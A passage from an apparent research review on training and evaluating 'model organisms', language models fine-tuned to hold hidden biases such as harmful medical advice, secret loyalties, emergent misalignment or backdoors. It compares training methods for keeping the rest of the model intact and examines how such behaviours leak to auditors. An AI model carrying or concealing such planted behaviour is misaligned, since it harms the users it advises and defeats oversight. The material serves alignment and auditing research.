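| Aggressive treatment | 9 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 0.741 | 0.875 | 0.921 | 0.958 |
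| Low doses | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 0.891 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.982 |
| Arthritis diagnosis | 8 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.937 | 0.980 |

Medical accuracy was higher with DPO than with SFT by 0.134, 0.097 and 0.169 for the three biases, and the two methods' 95% intervals do not overlap for any of them. General knowledge scores also rose, but by less, from 0.934–0.967 with SFT to 0.966–0.982 with DPO.

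It is less clear that the preference loss caused the improvement. For the age bias, Wang and colleagues used learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for DPO, because each method worked in a different range. Liu and colleagues found, when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, that lower learning rates alone can reduce forgetting. The two ranges meet at 0.0001, so comparing passing models trained at that rate would help to separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate. Wang and colleagues also added an explicit KL penalty to SFT, but this did not reproduce DPO's advantage, so the way DPO keeps the model close to the original may not be the main cause either.

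### Retraining the car-purchase models

A second experiment mostly removes the difference in learning rates. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train 720 models with hidden yes-or-no rules, including the car-purchase models mentioned earlier. For those models, the prompt lists ten features of a car, such as its brand, price and condition, and the rule is a decision tree that tests between one and four of them. Each model learned from 100,000 examples, written in about 1,000 templates so that it could not rely on the wording. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that exceeded 95% accuracy on new cases.

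Wang and colleagues trained a DPO counterpart for each of 80 models that had learned to answer without explanation, 20 for each size of rule. Each counterpart started from the same original model, learned the same rule and had to reach the same 95% accuracy. The averages below are percentages of the original model's scores. For reasoning, a judge tries to distinguish the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems from the original's, and 100% means the judge does no better than chance.

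| Training | General knowledge | Chat quality | Naturalness of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (Zhong and colleagues) | 96.6% | 85.7% | 46.7% |
| DPO (Wang and colleagues) | 97.8% | 94.1% | 88.0% |

In at least 63 of the 80 pairs of models, both models used the same learning rate. The other DPO models, most of which had four-feature rules, needed a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$ to reach 95%. A lower learning rate cannot explain DPO's gains on the 20 simplest rules, because both models in each of those pairs used the same one. On those rules, DPO raised chat quality from 89.6% to 95.2% and the naturalness of reasoning from 45.1% to 92.6%.

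One possible explanation is that SFT on 100,000 one-word replies may also teach the model to be brief, because it makes "yes" and "no" more probable than everything else the model might write. In a preference pair, both answers are one word long, so the DPO loss compares "yes" with "no" and does little to favour short replies in general. This would also fit the SFT models' failure to explain their decisions, though Wang and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

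DPO did not remove all the damage, and harder rules still caused more of it. With four-feature rules, the retrained models kept 92.2% of the original model's chat quality and 83.8% of its reasoning naturalness.

### Chat data and the style of reasoning

Wang and colleagues also mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, as Sheshadri and colleagues had done for AuditBench. They did so partly because earlier work had recommended it for hiding the traces that training leaves in activation differences, though their medical models had almost none to begin with.

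The training data contained equal amounts of bias data and chat data. The chat data came from Dolci, a collection for training OLMo 3, and covered open-ended conversation, instruction following and general knowledge. The DPO models were trained on preference pairs from Dolci, and the SFT models on single replies.

| Bias | Training | Reasoning naturalness, no chat data | With chat data | Medical accuracy, no chat data | With chat data |
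|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment | SFT | 0.950 | 0.804 | 0.741 | 0.712 |
| Aggressive treatment | DPO | 0.970 | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
| Low doses | SFT | 0.914 | 0.759 | 0.891 | 0.858 |
| Low doses | DPO | 0.953 | 0.887 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Arthritis diagnosis | SFT | 0.942 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.957 |
| Arthritis diagnosis | DPO | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.960 | 0.977 |

Reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons, by 0.028 to 0.157. The models had picked up the formatting of the chat data. About a quarter of Dolci's preferred replies contain bullet points. The original model used them in 1.5% of its solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% for DPO models trained without chat data and 11.1% for those trained with Dolci data.

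The original model and a DPO model trained without chat data both solved a problem about finding the largest angle of a triangle in a single paragraph. A model trained with Dolci reached the same answer but put each equation on its own line. When Wang and colleagues replaced Dolci with UltraFeedback, another public collection, the average solution length fell to 1.5 lines, from 3.2 for the original model, and the word "we" appeared less than half as often.

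Models trained on Dolci alone, with no medical cases, scored 0.813 for naturalness with SFT and 0.855 with DPO. These scores are close to those of the mixed models, so the chat data must account for most of the change.

The car-purchase models gave similar results. Zhong and colleagues had trained some versions with one part Dolci to four parts car data. Wang and colleagues tested one such model for each of the three smaller rule sizes, and the judge recognised the models' reasoning 97% to 99% of the time. Their chat quality was about 80% of the original's, compared with 85% to 90% for comparable SFT models without chat data. Zhong and colleagues also tried general web text, and chat quality fell to about 63%.

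Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should leave chat data out unless they need it for another reason, but their own results include such a reason, since chat data raised medical accuracy in four of the six comparisons. For the arthritis bias, it raised SFT from 0.791 to 0.957, almost level with DPO, and the intervals around the two SFT figures are far apart. With DPO, chat data also brought chat quality up to the original model's level for all three biases.

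This trade-off is not visible in the combined scores. For DPO on the age bias, the score barely changed, from 0.958 without chat data to 0.956 with it, because less natural reasoning offset the improvements in medicine and conversation. The mixed model would give an unrealistic advantage to an auditor who looks for odd phrasing in its reasoning. Someone studying how a competent medical model conceals a bias might still prefer it.

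Chat data may have fewer drawbacks if the original model writes the replies. The prompts would still cover everyday conversation, but the replies would have that model's formatting. Wang and colleagues did not try this, but de la Fuente and Conmy's results with rewritten training answers suggest it could help.

### Merging towards the original model

Merging takes a weighted average of the original model's weights $W_0$ and the trained model's weights $W_{\text{target}}$:

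$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{target}}$$

A merge ratio $q$ of 1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. With a LoRA adapter, $W_{\text{target}} = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, so

$$W = W_0 + \frac{q\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

which is the adapter scaling described earlier, with $\alpha$ multiplied by $q$. Merging needs no further training, and a researcher can test several ratios with one adapter.

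Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which describes a method for making a model helpful while keeping harm below a set limit. The method trains for one goal and then the other, and can finish by averaging the two sets of weights. Wang and colleagues skipped the second round of training and averaged the weights from the first round with those of the original model, which retains all its abilities.

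The formula for $p^*$ gives a reason to expect this to work. If a researcher averaged log-probabilities instead of weights, the result would be proportional to

$$p_0^{\,1-q}\,(p^*)^q \;\propto\; p_0\, e^{q r/\beta}$$

This is the model that the reward problem would produce with a KL penalty $1/q$ times as strong, so a ratio of 0.8 would correspond to a penalty 1.25 times as strong. Averaging weights has the same effect only if the log-probabilities change in proportion to the weights. That is at best roughly true, so researchers have to measure the result.

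Wang and colleagues followed one age-bias model trained with DPO through a range of merge ratios.

| Merge ratio | LoRA α | Scaling factor | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32 | 2.0 | 72% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 28.8 and 25.6 | 1.8 and 1.6 | 74–76% |
| 0.7 | 22.4 | 1.4 | at least 60% |
| 0.6 and below | 19.2 and below | 1.2 and below | below 60%, so it fails |

The behaviour persisted after a 20% reduction in the adapter's strength. Its rate rose from 72% to 76%, but that is a difference of only two of the 50 test cases, and the off-trigger rate did not change. As the adapter's strength was reduced towards the original model, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the naturalness of reasoning from 0.91 to 1.0. Some of that recovery may come at ratios below 0.7, where the model no longer passes.

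Lowering the ratio $q$ could reduce side effects more than it weakens the behaviour. Suppose training raises the log-odds of aggressive treatment for one young patient from −1.1 to +3.9, or from 25% to 98%, and the change in log-odds is proportional to $q$. The probability is still 95% at $q = 0.8$ and 80% at $q = 0.5$. The KL divergence caused by small shifts elsewhere falls faster because it grows roughly with the square of the shift, so at $q = 0.8$ it is about 64% of its original value.

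Merging scales the whole adapter by the same amount, so it cannot separate the behaviour from its side effects. It helps only when training has pushed the behaviour further than necessary. A KL penalty or counterfactual examples, by contrast, can change what the adapter learns.

Across all three biases, the average gains were small.

| Bias | Passes, DPO | Passes, merged | Medical accuracy, DPO | Medical accuracy, merged | Combined score, DPO | Combined score, merged |
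|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment | 8 of 36 | 13 of 135 | 0.875 | 0.921 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Low doses | 14 of 18 | 24 of 90 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Arthritis diagnosis | 12 of 18 | 21 of 90 | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

Merged models had the highest combined score for every bias, but the gain exceeded 0.01 only for the age bias. For the other two, the 95% intervals of the merged and unmerged models overlap. These DPO models were already so close to the original model that merging could restore little.

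The intervals for the merged averages are also too narrow, because all 315 merged candidates came from 63 trained models, at five ratios each, and many are near copies of one another. The merged group may also include versions of models that failed before merging because their off-trigger rate was too high. A fairer test would compare each merged model with the trained model it came from.

Only 58 of the 315 merged candidates (18%) passed, compared with 34 of the 72 unmerged DPO models (47%). Testing the failures takes computing time but no training, so the low pass rate is tolerable if a researcher needs only one good organism. Merging may be more useful for models that have lost more accuracy. The age-bias models trained with SFT kept only 74.1% of the original model's medical accuracy, but Wang and colleagues merged only DPO models in their main comparison.

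## The trade-off between learning the behaviour and keeping the rest

Training a model for longer usually strengthens the target behaviour but increases side effects, and not training it avoids them entirely. A method for limiting side effects is therefore useful only if it preserves more of the original model at the same rate of target behaviour. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test of such methods, because the model must give bad advice in one domain and normal answers everywhere else.

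### The best result at each target rate

Suppose a researcher tries several settings, each consisting of a method with a particular learning rate, penalty weight and amount of data. Setting $s$ gives a target rate $r_s$ and a preservation score $P_s$, such as the share of normal answers to general questions. The trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, is

$$F(r) = \max_{s\,:\,r_s \ge r} P_s$$

This is the best preservation score that any tested setting reaches with a target rate of at least $r$. The figures below are invented.

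| Setting | Target rate | Normal answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, strong training | 80% | 80% |
| Method A, medium training | 60% | 93% |
| Method A, weak training | 40% | 97% |
| Method B, strong training | 60% | 90% |
| Method B, weak training | 40% | 94% |

On a graph of preservation against target rate, the frontier falls from 97% preservation at a target rate of 40% to 80% preservation at a target rate of 80%. All three points on the frontier belong to method A, and both of method B's points lie below it. An ideal model would be in the top right corner, where both measures are highest.

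At a target rate of 40% or 60%, A preserves 3 points more than B. Somebody who ran only A's strong setting and B's weak one might conclude that B does less damage, because B preserves 14 points more in that comparison, but B also taught the model half as much.

The frontier also depends on how many settings the researcher tries. The best of twenty noisy results tends to look better than the best of three, even if the methods are equally good.

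### Seven methods on bad medical advice

In a project from spring 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm within medicine. Each method could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The researchers deliberately kept this protective data small, at less than a quarter of the training data, and did not make it cover every context where misalignment might appear. They compared seven methods:

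- Mixed fine-tuning adds the chat examples to the training data, in some runs with extra weight.
- A KL penalty on the chat examples holds the model's predictions near the original's.
- A representation penalty does the same for the internal states at every layer.
- Gradient projection removes part of each training step, as explained below.
- DPO trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers while SFT continues on the medical data.
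- Safe LoRA projects the adapter onto directions in which the weights of the chat model differ from those of its pretrained-only version.
- O-LoRA trains separate adapters for the two kinds of data and pushes them to use different directions.

For gradient projection, let $g_T$ be the gradient on the medical data and $g_A$ the gradient on the chat examples. The step uses

$$g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A$$

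which has no component along $g_A$. To a first approximation, a plain gradient step in this direction leaves the loss on the chat examples unchanged.

The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the behaviour and keeping the rest, and training for longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further. Mixed fine-tuning slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the chat examples more weight raised it, but the model then gave bad medical advice less often. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it off their graphs.

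The same examples helped in a KL penalty but did harm in the training mix, probably because SFT teaches the model to imitate their replies and the KL penalty does not. The replies came from a preference collection, not from the Qwen model, and a preferred reply may only be better than a poor alternative. A more diverse collection of safety examples worked better in the mix, so the poor result seems due more to these 300 examples than to mixing in general.

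The ranking also changed with the task. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers, including in medicine and geography. The protective data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of arithmetic and honesty, and the KL and representation penalties looked promising. Results varied widely over six training runs per method, so this ranking is much less certain than the medical one.

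### Five interventions and four requirements

Kaczér and colleagues studied the problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They set four requirements: training should not cause broad misalignment, should still allow narrow misalignment, should let the model learn harmless new tasks, and should keep its answers coherent. The second requirement matters most to makers of model organisms, because it amounts to learning the target behaviour.

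One study tested five interventions while training Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on harmful medical, legal and security advice. One intervention was the KL penalty on the training text. Another, LDIFS, penalised changes in the internal states on the same text and had almost no effect. The persona vector method added a direction associated with "evil" answers to the internal states during training, so that the weights would shift less in that direction. Inoculation prompting used a system prompt during training that told the model it was evil and malicious.

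The fifth intervention was interleaving, which mixes in general chat data. In the most elaborate version, Interleaving++, several models that are already misaligned help to choose the examples. Each example $d$ gets the score

$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_0(d)}{L_0(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss per token of the misaligned models, $L_0$ is the loss of the aligned model and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A reply with losses of 1.3 and 1.0 scores about 0.3. High-scoring replies are those that misaligned models find unusually hard to predict. The researchers took the highest-scoring examples but removed refusals, which had made the model's general answers less coherent.

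The table gives some of their results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical advice. For persona vectors, "strength" is the multiplier on the added direction.

| Setting | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, medical | Incoherent, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% | 32.1% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.03 | 10.3% | 2.9% | 52.5% | 20.0% |
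| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 35.8% | 3.5% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| Persona vectors, strength 1.5 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 49.5% | 5.3% |
| Persona vectors, strength 5 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 29.7% | 2.8% |
| Interleaving, 5% random data | 4.4% | 13.3% | 52.0% | 31.0% |
| Interleaving++, 5% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Interleaving++, 50% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 51.1% | 32.7% |

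The KL penalty with a weight of 0.03 nearly halved general misalignment without lowering the target rate, so a KL penalty can do more than weaken the training. This was unclear from cds-jb's medical pair, because the narrow twin had also learned less of the bad advice. The comparison is not exact, because cds-jb computed the penalty on separate anchors, and each row of the table comes from a single training run. Stronger penalties reduced general misalignment further, but mainly by reducing the medical behaviour as well.

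The three methods can be compared more fairly at settings where general misalignment is close to 1.5%. At those settings, the medical rate is 35.8% with the KL penalty, 49.5% with persona vectors and 52.4% with Interleaving++. Kaczér and colleagues concluded that persona vectors only partly allow narrow misalignment. However, their main comparison used a strength of 5, where the medical rate is only 29.7%. The weaker setting that gives 49.5% looks much better on medicine, but lowering the strength does not help on every subject. For legal advice, even a strength of 1 cut the in-domain rate from 22.7% to 13.7% and left general misalignment at 9.5%.

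The incoherent answers also affect the ranking. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent enough, and the judge may well mark some bad medical advice as incoherent because it makes no medical sense. With both plain SFT and Interleaving++ with 5% extra data, only 16% of medical answers were neither misaligned nor incoherent, compared with 45% for persona vectors at strength 1.5. The persona-vector model may therefore have learned to give bad advice less often than its target rate suggests, though its general answers were far more coherent.

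In the larger model, adding 5% extra data with Interleaving++ left general misalignment at 7.9%. Adding 20% reduced it to 1.2%, with a medical rate of 58.8%, compared with 64.3% for plain SFT. Adding 20% random chat prompts with replies from the original model gave a similar result, with 2.3% general misalignment and a medical rate of 62.0%. Only 0.4% of general answers were incoherent with this chat data, compared with 8.4% with Interleaving++. This supports the idea that chat data does less damage when the original model writes the replies.

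Some interventions also limited what the model could learn. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without intervention and to 88% with a KL penalty. With persona vectors, it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on their strength. The KL penalty on the training text also prevented the model from learning algebra with swapped operators.

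Both groups found that a KL penalty greatly reduces general misalignment, and that with a stronger penalty the model learns less of the target behaviour. They disagree about mixing in chat data. They used similar amounts, 300 examples for Azarbal and colleagues and 270 (5% of 5,400 training examples) for Kaczér and colleagues, so the source of the chat data probably matters more. The two groups also computed the KL penalty on different text (the training responses or separate chat) and defined misalignment differently. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 80 out of 100, because the original model never scored lower, while Kaczér and colleagues counted only coherent answers that scored below 30. A useful next experiment would be to compute the KL penalty on the examples that Interleaving++ selects.

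### Early stopping and learning schedules

The easiest way to balance the two goals is to stop training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and saved checkpoints during training. They looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, this checkpoint had learned 93% of the coding behaviour on average. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had learned 93% by step 8 of 40, and its alignment declined sharply after that.

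Medical advice gave a much worse trade-off. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the behaviour, and no run reached 90% before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to their test questions, many of which concern harm and safety and so are closely related to reckless medical advice. If so, the test partly measured the target behaviour. Their criterion is also lenient, because a small decline may not be statistically significant.

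Early stopping reduces the damage but leaves the training loss higher. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing the learning-rate schedule could avoid the damage at the same loss. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it partway, or raised and lowered it in repeated cycles. A sudden rise in the rate can move a model from one solution to another, which might have been narrower.

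None of the 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* combined meaningfully better alignment with a similar or lower training loss. Among pairs of runs in which one had both the lower loss and the higher alignment score, the largest difference in alignment was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions. With at least 200 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the apparent gain came from picking the best of many noisy comparisons. On 320 questions about harm, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice more closely tended to be less aligned.

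In this workshop paper, the researchers tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset. All the schedules also minimised the same loss, so the result is not evidence against methods that change the loss or the data. It does suggest that adjusting the learning rate over time is unlikely to produce a narrow solution with plain SFT.

### Why broad change is easy to learn

The simplest explanation for misalignment after fine-tuning is that the model forgets its alignment training. Forgetting may account for part of the effect of code, but it does not explain the effect of medical advice. If forgetting were the cause, harmless training data should also cause misalignment. In Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, training on secure code raised general misalignment from 0.1% to 1.3%, while insecure code raised it to 4.0%. The rate was 0.0% after training on good medical advice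 and 19.8% after bad medical advice.

Another explanation is that different prompts share internal representations. If a model represents a question about cough medicine and a question about boredom in partly the same way, a change in how it answers one will also affect the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's internal states on prompts before and after training. Directions extracted from the changes on training prompts also described most of the changes on unrelated test prompts. The more a test prompt's internal state overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar its change was to theirs. At the last token of the prompt in a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. These are correlations in internal states, so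 they do not show that the overlap causes the misaligned answers.

Other researchers think the model already has a general disposition that fits the training data. A careless or malicious character would give bad medical advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on every example. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that general misalignment is a more efficient solution than narrow misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those related to refusal and empathy. However, most of the features that changed greatly were not obviously related to alignment.

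In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical text after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Before any misaligned training, the differences in internal state pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions from the internal states throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

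The interventions are good evidence that these directions matter, but removing the directions also removed the narrow behaviour, so the trade-off is no better than not training the model at all. Nadaf also found that a first training step on ordinary chat favoured misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did, so the link at the start of training is not specific to bad data. All the results come from one model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on bad advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations, which also fits poorly with a single disposition.

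A proposal from 2026 points instead to the chat template, the marker tokens that a program places around each turn of a conversation. The same markers come before every reply, so a change in how the model responds to them would affect its replies to every prompt. The proposed remedy is a penalty specific to those tokens. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, since overlap at the last prompt token predicted the changes much better than overlap averaged over all prompt tokens did. But the last token also carries information about the whole question. A more direct test would be to ask a trained model the same questions with and without the template.

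These explanations are compatible. A general disposition could be one of the representations that prompts share, and the template could activate it. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the template causes most of the effect, a penalty on a few tokens might be enough, whereas a disposition that the target behaviour depends on would be harder to suppress without losing the behaviour.

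### Why the frontier is not a law

A frontier shows only the best settings tried so far, so it doesn't rule out a better one. Interleaving++ with 50% extra data already comes close to removing the trade-off for medical advice, with 0.1% general misalignment and almost the same medical rate as plain SFT. The main remaining drawback is a loss of coherence, which is only slightly greater than with plain SFT on both medical and general questions.

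A program could avoid most of the trade-off by classifying each prompt and switching on cds-jb's broad adapter only for medical questions. If the classifier were right 98% of the time on both medical and general questions, the system would give misaligned answers to about 42.7% of medical questions and 0.5% of general ones, compared with 32.2% and 3.8% for the narrow twin. Such a system would make a poor model organism, because an auditor could find the switch at once. But it shows that a system can give bad medical advice and still answer other questions normally, and that the difficulty is in getting one set of weights to learn both.

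The protective data matters as much as the method. Azarbal and colleagues showed this with a small artificial task in which a Gemma model named a colour from a point's coordinates and a trigger word. Once the model had learned the task perfectly, they trained it only on trigger words about positive emotions, such as "joyful", with the colours swapped. Accuracy fell to zero for every other category of trigger word. Adding examples with one word from another category usually protected that word and little else. With five words from one category, the protection often spread to other categories, but words about negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the trained words, were the hardest to protect. In the arithmetic experiment, only protective examples about greatest common divisors prevented false confirmations on that subject.

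A researcher could therefore improve the trade-off by choosing protective examples near the boundary of the target behaviour. But the choice of test questions can also make the trade-off look better than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models gave aligned answers to the standard questions but could still be misaligned when a prompt contained cues from the code training. These models would score near the top for preserving other behaviour if tested only on the standard questions, and lower if the test also included prompts with those cues.

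## Measuring what the model has lost

Apart from the implanted behaviour, a model organism may keep the original model's abilities, its habits, or both. The car-purchase models trained with SFT, for example, kept nearly all of the original's general knowledge but much less of its style of reasoning. Most tests measure abilities, although an auditor may notice a change in habits first.

### Knowledge, conversation and instructions

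MMLU, the usual knowledge test, asks multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. It is quick to run and would reveal a serious loss of knowledge, but a model can choose the right letters and still be unable to hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues report each organism's score as a share of the original model's, which can make losses look small. The original OLMo2-1B answered 38.6% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so a version that had forgotten everything would still have a relative score of about 0.65.

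MT-Bench measures chat quality with 80 open questions, and a second language model rates the replies out of 10. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the organism with false baking facts. Both showed the target behaviour equally often, but one answered ordinary chat messages normally while the other began to repeat itself. MT-Bench can detect this kind of failure, but it is less useful for small differences. OLMo2-1B scored 5.34, and the 95% intervals for its organisms were about half a point either way, so a loss of 5% could easily be noise. The rating also depends on how good a reply is, not how closely it matches the original model's, so a model whose opinions had changed could score as well as before.

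IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. An organism that keeps to the word limit but writes falsehoods would still pass. XSTest measures over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous.

### Perplexity, preferences and reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, usually web pages. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

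$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, whereas the KL penalty measures how far its predictions have shifted from the original model's. An organism might predict some tokens better than the original and others worse, so its perplexity could stay the same even though many of its predictions had changed.

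Preference coherence is a less familiar measure of how consistently a model chooses between outcomes. Researchers ask the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fit a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much the model values it. The model is coherent if its choices follow a clear ranking rather than being close to random. The measure does not detect a change of values, because a model that reversed a firm preference would be just as coherent if it held the new preference equally firmly.

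Wang and colleagues measure the naturalness of reasoning with a judge that sees a few solutions from each model and then has to say which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right with frequency $a$, the score is

$$S = \min\big(2(1-a),\,1\big)$$

An accuracy of 50% gives a score of 1, and an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5. The averages for the medical-bias models ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, so the judge was right only about 51% to 62% of the time. The models' style had changed, but a reader of a single solution would seldom notice.

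The test uses 100 school mathematics problems that both models solve correctly, so it cannot detect new mistakes or odd reasoning about medicine. It also scores natural models slightly too low. If a judge could not tell the models apart, its accuracy over 100 solutions would still vary by about 5 percentage points between tests. Lucky guesses would lower the score, but unlucky ones could not raise it above 1, so a perfectly natural model would average about 0.96. The medical models trained with DPO and no chat data averaged 0.953 to 0.970, and may be as natural as a test of this size can show.

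### What earlier researchers reported

Wang and colleagues checked 11 earlier works on model organisms for five measurements. One of these, activation naturalness, tests whether the training subject can be read from the activation difference.

| Measurement | Reported | Partly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 11 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 4 | 0 |
| Chat quality | 0 | 4 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 1 | 1 |
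| Naturalness of activations | 1 | 2 |

Three of the works, including AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery*, reported only the target rate, and none of the others fully reported more than one additional measurement. *Sleeper Agents* included benchmark scores, which rose or fell by 1% to 6%. Szablewski and colleagues also measured off-trigger rates, which the table does not count separately, but these would not have revealed that the baking organism repeated itself.

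### Damage in released organisms

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note published in June 2026 by the research group Arcadia Alignment, describes tests on three collections of released organisms: models with emergent misalignment, AuditBench, and Open Character Training, a set of adapters that give a model a character such as "poetic", "mathematical" or "loving". The group used MMLU, IFEval, XSTest, perplexity on a million tokens of web text, and preference coherence.

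Most of the organisms did well on MMLU, but many followed instructions considerably worse than their originals and had higher perplexity. Almost all lost a good deal of preference coherence, and none came close to its original on every measure. The emergent-misalignment models lost coherence at every size, though they lost less where the original model had little. To check the coherence measure, the team also tested ordinary models and found that more capable models within a family had more coherent preferences.

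The team found two further problems by reading the models' replies. Qwen3-14B normally writes out its reasoning between special tags before it answers. An AuditBench version trained to defer to users did this correctly only 56% of the time, against 100% for the original. Sometimes it left the tags out, and sometimes it put junk between them, such as the Chinese word for "law enforcement". When the team forced the model to start a tagged reasoning section, it still seemed able to reason effectively.

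Organisms also repeated their training text in unrelated answers. AuditBench's synthetic documents describe PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant from the fictitious Nexus Research Institute. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the organism trained to flatter users replied that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns. The team collected 18,584 completions from Qwen-14B models trained on these documents, with no system prompt about PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or the institute.

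Some of those mentions came in answers about AI, where they are less strange. In a sample of 300 mentions, the team judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs, which would be about 6% of all completions. Around half of these also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. An auditor who sent such a model 100 ordinary prompts could expect about three replies that revealed the hidden behaviour.

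### Which findings survive the replies

One of AuditBench's developers replied to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template with no thinking tags, because a model that writes out its reasoning is harder to train to keep a secret. They had hardly used the Qwen models, and all their core results came from Llama. Training without reasoning probably explains the fall from 100% to 56%. If so, the fall is weak evidence about model organisms in general, though it is still a defect for anyone who runs those Qwen models with thinking switched on. Another researcher had seen full fine-tuning on answers without reasoning destroy Qwen3-32B's ability to reason, while adapters sometimes made its reasoning odd and sometimes left it normal.

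In a third reply, a critic disputed most of the benchmark evidence, arguing that perplexity is a poor measure for models trained to chat, that the losses on MMLU were very small, and that the larger ones occurred in models with characters such as "poetic" or "humorous", which nobody would expect to answer exam questions normally. The critic also expected these models to follow precise instructions less well, and thought a model pushed hard towards "goodness" might well refuse more. The critic was surprised only by a fall in instruction-following for a version of Llama 3 8B with the "goodness" character.

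The objection to perplexity is largely right. Each organism was compared with its own chat-trained original, so a rise in perplexity shows that training changed the model's predictions, but not that the model became worse at anything a user would care about. The argument about character is also reasonable for the character-trained models. It is weaker for an organism with a narrow hidden behaviour, because a secret loyalty does not explain why a model would ignore a word limit.

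Preference coherence is harder to judge. The loss was large and widespread, and the critic allowed that it might reflect something real. But in the emergent-misalignment models, the target behaviour itself could cause the loss. Suppose the original model prefers honesty to theft 95% of the time, and the trained model has the opposite preference in 40% of its answers. The trained model would then choose honesty 59% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05), which looks like near-indifference even though it had a firm preference each time. Checking whether coherence also fell on choices unrelated to harm would help to distinguish this effect from general damage.

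Nobody disputed the leakage, the most important finding for auditing. The exact rate may be slightly too high, since "Nexus" is a common name for invented companies, and it applies to the Qwen models rather than the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. However, independent researchers replied that they had found similar leakage in many other public organisms, including ones with backdoors. Their method generates many completions from short openings and ranks them by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. Completions that revealed the implanted behaviour often appeared among the top 10 or top 100. The researchers also reported that an auditor given these completions found the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 73% of the time on average, better than with any other tool tested so far. The method would presumably not help auditors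 with a deceptive model that had never been trained on documents about its own deception.

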